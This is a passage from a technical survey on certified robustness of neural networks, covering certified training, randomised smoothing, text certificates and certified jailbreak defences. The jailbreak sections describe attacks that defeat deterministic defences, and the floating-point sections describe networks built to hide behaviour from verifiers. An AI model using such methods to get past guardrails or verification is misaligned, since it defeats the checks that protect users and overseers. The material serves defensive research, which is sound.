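| Training method | Dataset and radius | Seeds | Average certified accuracy | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST, 0.007 | 10 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| IBP | MNIST, 0.3 | 3 | 93.8% | 0.10 |
| MTL-IBP | MNIST, 0.3 | 3 | 93.8% | 0.21 |
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3 | 55.3% | 0.68 |
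| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3 | 64.0% | 0.37 |
| SABR | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3 | 35.0% | 0.62 |
| MTL-IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 3 | 27.5% | 0.21 |

Across all six methods and five settings in CTBench, the standard deviation was at most 0.68 points. Kaulen and colleagues found a maximum of 0.5 points in their repeated runs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but 30 small values are unlikely to be due to chance. Certified training therefore seems to remove most of the variation that Le and Cao observed.

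The remaining variation is still enough to hide small differences. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the three-seed averages for IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP all lie between 34.9% and 35.3%, so these runs can't show which of the five is best. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.7 points, far more than variation between seeds can explain.

Le and Cao also tested whether a network that scores well because of its random seed keeps its advantage on new images. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' scores on one half with their scores on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but fell as low as 0.31 on Mars photographs, where the task is to recognise frost. The small number of images may explain much of the low correlation. With 50 images, a score of around 60% can shift by about 7 points depending on which images are sampled, while the standard deviation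 between seeds was only 5.9 points.

### What a comparable result has to state

Two certified accuracies are comparable only if a reader can tell what differed besides the training method. A paper should therefore report:

- The norm, the radius, the dataset and the exact network. The name CNN7 alone is not enough, since CTBench doubles the step size of the last convolution for Tiny ImageNet.
- Clean and certified accuracy for the same network, preferably at several trade-offs.
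- Accuracy under a strong attack, which shows how many more images a better verifier could certify.
- The verifier, the time limit, the hardware and the number of test images. Kaulen and colleagues ran their verifier on H100 processors and Mao and colleagues used slower ones, so the same 1,000 seconds allowed different amounts of computation.
- The number of hyperparameter settings tried, and the images used to choose between them.
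- The number of seeds, with the average and standard deviation instead of the best run.

In CTBench, a CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP has 78.9% clean and 64.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 points. The verifier was MN-BaB, run on one L4 graphics processor for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The hyperparameters were tuned on those same images.

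## How far do these methods scale?

Most certified ℓ∞ results so far come from CNN7, a seven-layer network, on images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Whether the same methods would work at larger scales depends on which of five kinds of size increases, because each causes different problems.

- Parameters: more weights mean more computation, but not always a harder proof. α,β-CROWN solved every problem it faced on a 138-million-parameter image classifier in 2026, and LipNeXt's certified image models have up to two billion parameters.
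- Input size: the same ℓ∞ radius allows a longer Euclidean change in a larger image. At ε = 1/255 the longest is 0.43 for a 64 × 64 colour image and 1.52 for a 224 × 224 one.
- Number of classes: the margin has to stay positive against every rival class, and some methods compute a separate bound for each.
- Perturbation radius: ReLU networks trained with interval bounds have stayed near 35% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 since 2021.
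- Type of architecture: most methods grew up on ReLU networks with convolutions. α,β-CROWN still leaves many problems unsolved on very small vision transformers.

For each family of verifiers, Li and colleagues list the largest dataset it had scaled to and how its computation grows with the number of layers, l, and the number of neurons per layer, w.

| Verifier | Largest dataset | Growth of computation |
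|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | MNIST | 2^(lw) |
| Branch and bound | CIFAR-10 | 2^(lw) |
| Linear bounds | Tiny ImageNet | lw³ |
| Interval bounds | Tiny ImageNet | lw² |
| Lipschitz bounds | Tiny ImageNet | lw² |
| Randomised smoothing with S samples | ImageNet | Slw² |

An ordinary forward pass takes about lw² operations. Interval bounds take a small multiple of that, and linear bounds take up to w times as many operations as a forward pass. The exponential entries are worst cases. The list is also a few years old. Lipschitz networks have since been scaled to full-size ImageNet photographs, and branch and bound now solves many verification problems on Tiny ImageNet.

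### What a training step costs

Mao and colleagues estimate that a training step using an attack with M steps, counting restarts, takes M + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary training step. The table lists such estimates alongside measured ratios, which for gradient penalties and PGD come from Finlay and Oberman and from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Shi and colleagues measured 54.8 seconds per epoch for IBP, compared with 30.0 for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP was 1.5 to 3.5 times slower than IBP.

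| Method | Estimated cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | about 2 | 2.5 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 4 | 3.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 5.8 |
| IBP | 2 | 1.8 |
| CROWN-IBP, ten classes | up to 20 | about 3 to 6 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4 | – |
| SABR or MTL-IBP | M + 2 | – |

CROWN-IBP trains much faster than estimated, partly because it uses the linear bound only while the perturbation radius is growing. Wong and Kolter's older dual method can be hundreds of times slower than IBP on deep networks.

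Lipschitz methods can require even less compute. Power iteration adds under 1% to the compute for a batch of 128 images. LipNeXt's orthogonal update requires extra matrix multiplications, but their compute doesn't depend on batch size, so they are a small share of the total when the batch is large.

Memory use grows for similar reasons. IBP stores two numbers per neuron for the backward pass, while ordinary training stores one. CROWN-IBP without loss fusion also stores a row of coefficients for every class. Shi and colleagues had to split some batches to fit the training on one graphics processor.

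TAPS takes longer to train when there are more classes, because it attacks the later layers separately for each class. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the attacked part contained five ReLU layers, training took about nine times as long as with IBP.

### Wider intervals and longer proofs

A bound that is quick to compute can still become too loose to be useful as the network grows. Interval widths add up, while ordinary signals partly cancel, so the intervals grow with both depth and width. With PyTorch's default weights, giving each neuron four times as many inputs makes each layer widen the intervals twice as much, so after seven layers they are 128 times wider than in the original network. Shi and colleagues' initialisation stops this growth at the start of training, but keeping the bounds tight still restricts the signs of the weights. That may be why doubling the width of CNN7 did not improve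 IBP's results at 8/255.

Verification requires further computing time. Mao and colleagues measured the following times on one L4 graphics processor, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per test image.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 3.3 h | 36 h |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TAPS | 31 h | 31 h |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 10 h | 75 h |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19 h | 1.4 h |
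| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | TAPS | 78 h | 4.2 h |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 42 h | 1.4 h |

On CIFAR-10, verifying the MTL-IBP network took more than seven times as long as training it. Training computes one quick-to-compute bound per image, whereas branch and bound may have to split a single image into thousands of cases. On Tiny ImageNet, training took longer than verification. The radius there is smaller, and these networks misclassify at least 64% of the test images, which then need no proof.

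### Randomised smoothing: certainty traded for size

Randomised smoothing reached ImageNet years before the deterministic methods did, because it needs no bounds on the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019 and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their certificate applies to a new, smoothed classifier built around the original network:

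1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the image, and repeat this to get many noisy copies.
2. Classify each copy with the original network, and take the most common class as the answer.
3. Classify a fresh, larger set of noisy copies and count how often that class appears. From the count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the class's true probability under noise.
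4. If p is above ½, certify the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the Gaussian quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument, which Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, recast as a knapsack problem. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. Of all the networks that are right with probability p before the move, which one loses the most? It is the network whose correct answers lie on the noisy images that the move makes least likely. For Gaussian noise, those images fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's direction, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the probability of a correct answer is

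$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above ½ as long as d is less than R. No other network with the same p can do worse.

The two-input network answers correctly when x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both positive. At (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.25, noise must lower x₂ by more than two standard deviations to make it negative, which happens 2.3% of the time, and x₁ + x₂ almost never turns negative. The probability p of a correct answer under noise is therefore 0.977, the corresponding normal quantile is 2.0, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5, the same as the true radius of the original network. In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. If the network classifies 977 of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p is about 0.958 and the certified radius falls to 0.43.

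Sampling also caps the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies are classified correctly, p is 0.99993 and R is 3.8σ. Using a million copies raises the cap only to about 4.35σ. Adding more noise also raises the cap, but hides more of the image.

The smoothed classifier also requires sampling at run time, so each answer takes many forward passes, while a Lipschitz network needs only one. Its certificates can also be wrong. With a failure probability of 0.1% per image, a test set of 10,000 images could contain around ten false certificates. The guarantee is also weak for ℓ∞ changes. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 coordinates, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of only 1/388, or 0.66/255.

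### Regularisers made for smoothing

An ordinary network classifies noisy images badly, which keeps p low. The simplest remedy is to train on noisy images. Three better-known methods go further by each adding a term to the loss. Below, η₁ to η_k are noise samples, F(x) is the vector of the network's class probabilities, F̄ is its average over the noisy copies, and F̄_y is the value of that average for the correct class.

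SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2019, is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. Its loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}F_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\Big).$$

PGD searches for one change δ that lowers the average over all the copies. With ten attack steps and eight copies, this takes 80 evaluations per image before each weight update.

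MACER, by Zhai and colleagues (2020), needs no attack. For images that the smoothed classifier already gets right, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sigma}{2}\max\big\{0,\;\gamma-\Phi^{-1}(\bar F_y)+\Phi^{-1}(\bar F_j)\big\},$$

where j is the strongest wrong class. Half the difference between the two quantiles, times σ, is the certified radius when there are several classes. MACER therefore raises the estimated radius directly, until it reaches σγ/2.

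Consistency regularisation, by Jeong and Shin (2020), adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar F\,\|\,F(x+\eta_i)\big)+\mu H(\bar F),$$

where the entropy H is large when the average prediction is uncertain. The first term makes the copies agree and the second makes them agree on a confident answer. A similar penalty on random changes gave an ordinary network almost no protection against PGD. The idea works better here because the smoothed classifier's guarantee depends only on how the network answers under random noise.

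The three losses cannot certify robustness because they use only a handful of noisy copies per image, far too few for a confidence bound. The proof still comes from the large sample taken after training.

### Transformers and attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image. Each token is a vector. In an attention layer, a token takes the dot product of its own vector with every other, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors. (In a real layer, learned matrices first transform the vectors.)

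*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) builds on an earlier proof that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For example, if attention without learned weights is applied to three single-number tokens, x, t and −t, the output for the first token changes at a rate of (1 + 2t²)/3 near x = 0. This slope is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The attention weights depend on products of the inputs, so larger tokens make attention more sensitive, and no single constant covers all inputs. If the tokens stay within a fixed size, a constant exists, but it may be very large.

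To obtain a bound, Newhouse and colleagues divided the dot products by the vectors' dimension instead of its square root and removed layer normalisation. In a network with N layers, they replaced the usual residual sum with (N − 1)/N times the input plus 1/N times the block's output, which keeps the bound from growing as long as each block's constant is at most 1. They also limited the norms of the weights after every training step. The table shows their results for transformers with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text.

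| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate, because the certified radius is the margin divided by the bound. The bound is probably also very loose, since the activations are small. Depth is again the problem. If each of 12 blocks has a constant of 100, averaging with the input still leaves a factor of 9.25 per block, and these factors multiply to about 4 × 10¹¹. A much smaller transformer, with two million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2.

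Image models can avoid the problem by leaving out attention. LipNeXt does this, as does *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025), which adapts ShiftViT, a transformer-like network that shifts channels instead of using attention. *LipShiFT* describes high-dimensional attention modules and large inputs as the main obstacles to training transformers with tight Lipschitz bounds.

### Certificates for text

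Changing every pixel by 1/255 alters an image only slightly, but a word in a text either stays the same or becomes another word, whose vector may be far from the original's. The natural measures of distance between texts therefore count changes. The ℓ0 distance, or Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which two texts differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Adding one word at the front of a sentence gives a Levenshtein distance of 1, but may change every position in the Hamming count.

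Certified training reached text in 2019, when Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues applied IBP to word substitutions and Huang and colleagues applied it to substitutions of symbols. Each word gets a list of permitted substitutes. Five options for each of 20 words give about 95 trillion sentences, too many to test one by one. IBP instead draws a box around the vectors of all the options for a word and passes the boxes through the network. Suppose the two-input network reads one word, with the vector (1, 0.5), whose substitutes have the vectors (0.8, 0.7) and (1.2, 0.3). The lowest margin of the three is 0.6. The box also contains points such as (0.8, 0.3) that belong to no word, so IBP's bound is only 0.2, but that is enough for a proof. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, not paraphrases or extra words. Work on this problem continues, for example in *S-GBT* (2026).

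Lipschitz bounds can handle insertions and deletions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsLev, a 2024 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant in Levenshtein distance. If the top class leads by 2.5 and one edit can change that lead by at most 1, no two edits can change the prediction. Certifying this takes one forward pass. The method applies to convolutional classifiers but not to transformers with attention, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes it as a first step.

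### Guarantees for large language models

The available guarantees concern classifiers or depend on assumptions about the attack. No result described here proves anything about the text that a currently deployed large language model generates.

Free text is harder to certify than a label because a model writes one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adds that a changed token is not always harmful, so a certificate that forbids every change is too strict. Its certificates address a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. *CluCERT* (2025) avoids generation by treating the language model as a text classifier, and certifies how many words can change without changing the label.

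SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, defends against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the certificate in full. If each copy defeats the attack with probability α, the defence holds with probability

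$$\sum_{t\ge N/2}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For α = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. But the formula for α assumes that the attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It proposes the weaker assumption that attacks fail with probability at least 1 − ε. Under both assumptions, the guarantee depends on measurements of known attacks, so it could fail against a new kind of attack.

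Chen and colleagues removed that assumption by certifying a detector that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. They built detectors from GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, and from Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Their smoothing replaces or masks each token with probability β = 0.1 and averages the detector's scores. On 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens for GPT-4o and 1.54 for Llama-3-8B.

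The guarantee is only that, with 99% confidence for each prompt, the average score stays above 0.000046 whichever tokens the attacker replaces within the radius. For a detector that answers only yes or no, this means flagging about one noisy copy in 22,000. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts, but did not independently measure how many harmless prompts the detector would flag in general. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average radius fell to zero in the configurations they checked.

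Their masking version shows why. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the masks hide all of them in a share βʳ of the noisy copies, and only those copies are sure to look the same as before. The guaranteed score is therefore

$$p-(1-\beta^r).$$

To guarantee robustness for two tokens, the detector must flag more than 99% of the noisy copies of the original prompt, and for three tokens, more than 99.9%. Even if it flags all one million copies, the guarantee does not extend beyond four tokens. Repeating each request up to five times, to make it longer and easier to recognise, never raised the average guarantee above 3.94 tokens.

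More noise helps with long prompts, but the radius is also limited because a few replacements can change a prompt's meaning. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that about three well-chosen replacements can make an average request in their set harmless, at which point a detector that follows meaning should change its answer. Common attacks append about 20 tokens, far more than either radius covers. In a separate test with padding after the prompt and β = 0.25, the certificate for Llama-3-8B covered 6.41 replacements within the smoothed region.

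Attacks give an upper estimate of robustness. Chen and colleagues strengthened an existing attack and cut the share of harmful requests refused to 0% for almost every defence without randomness on three open models. Randomised defences still refused 62% to 88%, but probably because random changes hinder the search for an attack. As with gradient masking, their true robustness may be lower.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to judge prompts with randomly hidden tokens, a counterpart to training on noisy images, and claim an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when the model sees 70% of the prompt. This is impossible under their own proof, which requires the probability of the top answer to exceed that of the other by more than 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the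 probability that every replaced token is hidden. For one replaced token ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The printed theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which does not follow from the proof. Even that condition could certify at most seven tokens with the 100,000 samples they used.

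## What does a robustness proof leave uncovered?

A robustness proof covers one mathematical function and one set of inputs. In use, a network also receives inputs outside that set, and the program that runs it does not compute exactly that function. Even a proof without these gaps can establish the wrong property.

### New inputs and missing labels

The proofs behind a certified accuracy cover only the balls around test images. A new photograph almost never lies in any of those balls, so certifying it requires running the verifier again. Bukhari and colleagues therefore warn that such proofs give no real guarantee for unseen data. The certified accuracy is still a statistical estimate for new images from the same source. With 10,000 test images that nobody used for tuning, the certified share among new images should be within about one percentage point of the measured one, but this estimate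 can't identify which of them are safe.

Checking every new input is practical if interval or Lipschitz bounds are enough for the proof. But networks trained with MTL-IBP usually need branch and bound, which is too slow to run in a moving car.

New inputs also come without a label. Le and Cao define local robustness as an unchanged answer, whether or not that answer is right. A certificate for a new image therefore shows only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball around the image, and that answer may be wrong.

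An attacker may also have altered the input before it arrives. Suppose the attacker moves the two-input network's original input from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.2), within the allowed radius of 0.3. The network's answer is still right, but the true radius at the new point is only 0.2, so a check at radius 0.3 fails. To pass the check after every possible attack, the original input would have to be robust at twice the allowed radius, 0.6, but its true radius is only 0.5.

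### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Many harmless changes to a photograph are large in every common norm. Brightening each pixel by a tenth of the intensity range is an ℓ∞ change of 25.5/255, about three times the largest radius commonly used for CIFAR-10. Moving a white digit one pixel to the side turns some pixels from black to white, which is the largest ℓ∞ change possible. Adding a white 3 × 3 sticker to a black part of a colour image is an ℓ2 change of 5.2, while Lipschitz methods usually certify a radius of 0.14.

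Enlarging the ball doesn't help. At ℓ∞ radius 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image, so no network can be robust at two images from different classes.

A better approach is to specify the change to the image directly. A rotation depends on a single angle, so a verifier can enclose all the images that a range of angles produces. Balunović and colleagues certified networks against rotations in this way in 2019, and Chiang and colleagues used interval bounds to certify them against adversarial patches in 2020. Each proof covers only the changes specified.

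No simple formula describes the difference between two hospitals' scanners. Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a generator network to imitate such differences and verified a classifier over a range of the generator's settings. The guarantee depends on how well the generator matches the real differences.

The evidence on whether robust training helps with changes outside the ball is mixed. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training gave little protection against rotations and shifts, while Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. The CTBench study concluded that certified training has the potential to improve accuracy on shifted data. However, certified networks start with lower clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 35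 points less accurate than an ordinary network on clean images, so even if a shift did not affect it, the ordinary network would have to lose 35 points for the two to be equally accurate.

### Constant where the answer should change

A robustness specification assumes that every input in the ball has the same correct answer. If that is false, a proof of robustness also proves that the network misclassifies some input in the ball. Suppose the correct class for the two-input network changes when x₂ falls below 0.3. The proof at (1, 0.5) with radius 0.3 is still valid, but it guarantees a wrong answer at (1, 0.2).

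In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to MNIST digits that led human judges to see different digits, while certified networks provably kept their original answers. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse at detecting such changes. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only if the correct answer stays the same within it.

### Why a proof over real numbers can fail

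Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as real-number arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 16,777,217 needs one more binary digit than the format keeps. Subtracting before adding gives 1.

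Rounding can break a property that is true of real numbers. In exact arithmetic, the activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a 32-bit example in which increasing the input from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute robustness claims by MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Their search had three steps:

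1. Darken a certified test image until the proof only just succeeds, so that a further change in brightness of one part in ten million would make it fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin is closest to zero.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that image, keeping it inside the ball, until the running program gives a wrong answer.

The search was tested on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the successes.

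Jia and Rinard darkened the images to bring their robustness to the edge of what could be proved, so their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary certificates fail. The largest margin they overcame was 0.00032. Rounding is probably a small risk when the worst margin is much larger than this and nobody has tampered with the network. It is still a risk for natural images, since *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

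CROWN's looser bounds happened to give some protection. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for the darkened images. Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well as the input to get a false proof from CROWN.

Someone who supplies a network can hide behaviour in it that only certain hardware or software triggers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built such networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A simplified version adds the term −2·ReLU(1 − c) to the margin of the two-input network, where c is the sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. Over real numbers, c is 1 and the term is zero, so every proof about the original network also holds for the modified one. On a machine that computes c from left to right in 32-bit floating point, c is 0 and the margin at (1, 0.5) falls from 1 to −1.

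If a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, the resulting interval is guaranteed to contain the program's output only if both use the same order of operations. A verifier that subtracts first still finds that c is exactly 1 and certifies the network. On parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next, so a sound verifier would have to cover every order that might occur. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable.

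### The 3% figure

Le and Cao cite a floating-point benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0 by Manino and colleagues, in which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong. The figure describes eight general-purpose software verifiers, which check C programs and take rounding into account, and not neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. Manino and colleagues gave each tool 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and allowed 900 seconds of processor time per problem. The table adds up the results of all eight tools.

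| Verdict | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 793 | 10.9% |
| False alarm | 215 | 2.9% |
| Wrongly reported safe | 10 | 0.1% |
| No definite verdict | 6,278 | 86.0% |

Of the definite verdicts, 22% were wrong. Most of these were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify anything unsafe. The ten false proofs all came from one tool, PeSCo, and make up 4% of the 265 "safe" verdicts. The bigger obstacle is that the tools rarely reached a verdict on whole networks.

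Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, one of the eight tools, and found that those from 2022 and 2023 wrongly reported many programs as safe. Nobody had noticed the cause, a faulty implementation of one proof method, until an earlier version of the benchmark exposed it. In the next version of ESBMC, the number of errors on the benchmark fell from 295 to zero.

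VNN-COMP has only a partial safeguard against such errors. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They check each counterexample by running the network in a standard program, but they reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. PyRAT's developers say their tool maintains floating-point soundness.

### Remedies for rounding errors

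Several remedies exist, each with a cost or a restriction:

- Verifying a slightly larger ball, or requiring a larger margin, leaves room for rounding. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because the designer of a network can magnify its rounding errors.
- Outward rounding in the verifier gives valid bounds for one specified implementation. Switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a 16-bit format can invalidate them.
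- Reproducible software libraries fix the order of operations. *TAO* (2025) notes that they reduce speed and take considerable engineering work.
- Exact arithmetic removes rounding altogether, but both the verifier and the deployed network have to use it, and it is probably too slow for large networks.
- Quantised networks use only multiples of a fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

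Quantisation is the most promising of these for a network that must run fast, because it makes the program match the function in the proof. When Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training for quantised networks much less than for ordinary ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending formal guarantees to AI systems in general by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. Robustness verification is a very small example, in which the perturbation ball serves as the world model and the specification requires the network's answer to stay the same.

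The proof holds only relative to the world model, just as the VerticalCAS proofs hold only for the pilot behaviour that they assume.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for a general system. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about a model applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate, and that the most serious threats involve processes too complex to model well. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that a "safety-critical AI system" is a logical impossibility, because traditional safety engineering requires a list of the cases a system must handle, and AI is by definition for tasks where nobody can make such a list. This argument depends too much on its definition of AI. The ACAS Xu networks are AI in the ordinary sense, and their ten safety rules cover infinitely many situations without listing them.

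Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that a specification doesn't have to define harm. For a narrow task, it can forbid more than necessary, like a rule that keeps aircraft 100 feet apart. A world model can include uncertainty, so that the proof bounds the probability of harm. A monitor can also switch to a simpler backup system when observations stop matching the model. These replies are convincing for a flight controller but much weaker for an assistant that writes text, because the harm depends on what readers do with the text, and nobody has a model of human behaviour accurate enough to give a useful bound.

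*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that complete verification of a general system is impossible, partly because of Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

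But nobody has to approve that program. A gatekeeper can refuse everything that comes without a proof, and developers can design systems to make proofs possible, as in certified training. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper can't judge every program correctly but can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. He also shows that a time limit makes every rule decidable, although in the worst case checking takes about as long as running the program for the whole limit. An image classifier performs a fixed number of operations per input, so the obstacle to verifying it is the amount of computation required, not Rice's theorem.

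### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publicised a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep an AI system from producing prohibited content. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The argument concerns a checker that accepts only valid proofs of true statements:

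1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" for each prompt x that the policy prohibits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prohibited prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
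3. This program consists of a fixed search routine and the number n. Storing n takes only about 20 bits when n is a million, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of any such statement, even though many of them are true.

The unprovable statements are about the length of programs that output x, not whether x is harmful or whether a guardrail blocks it. The search in step 2 even assumes that a program can list all the prohibited prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that every policy has adversarial prompts that will evade it doesn't follow, because a filter that refuses every prompt is a finite guardrail that no prompt can evade. That filter is useless, but one that accepts only a fixed list of approved questions is also finite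 and can be useful.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for systems that limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle hold the right decision for each one. The table would be far too large to build, and someone would still have to define the right decisions.

His theorem therefore doesn't conflict with robustness proofs. Verifying a fixed ReLU network over a perturbation ball is a finite problem, even though the ball contains infinitely many points, and two cases were enough for the two-input network.

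NIST recommends searching constantly for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, so that attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sound even without the theorem. A proof over a defined set of prompts can't replace this work, because an attacker can choose a prompt outside the set.
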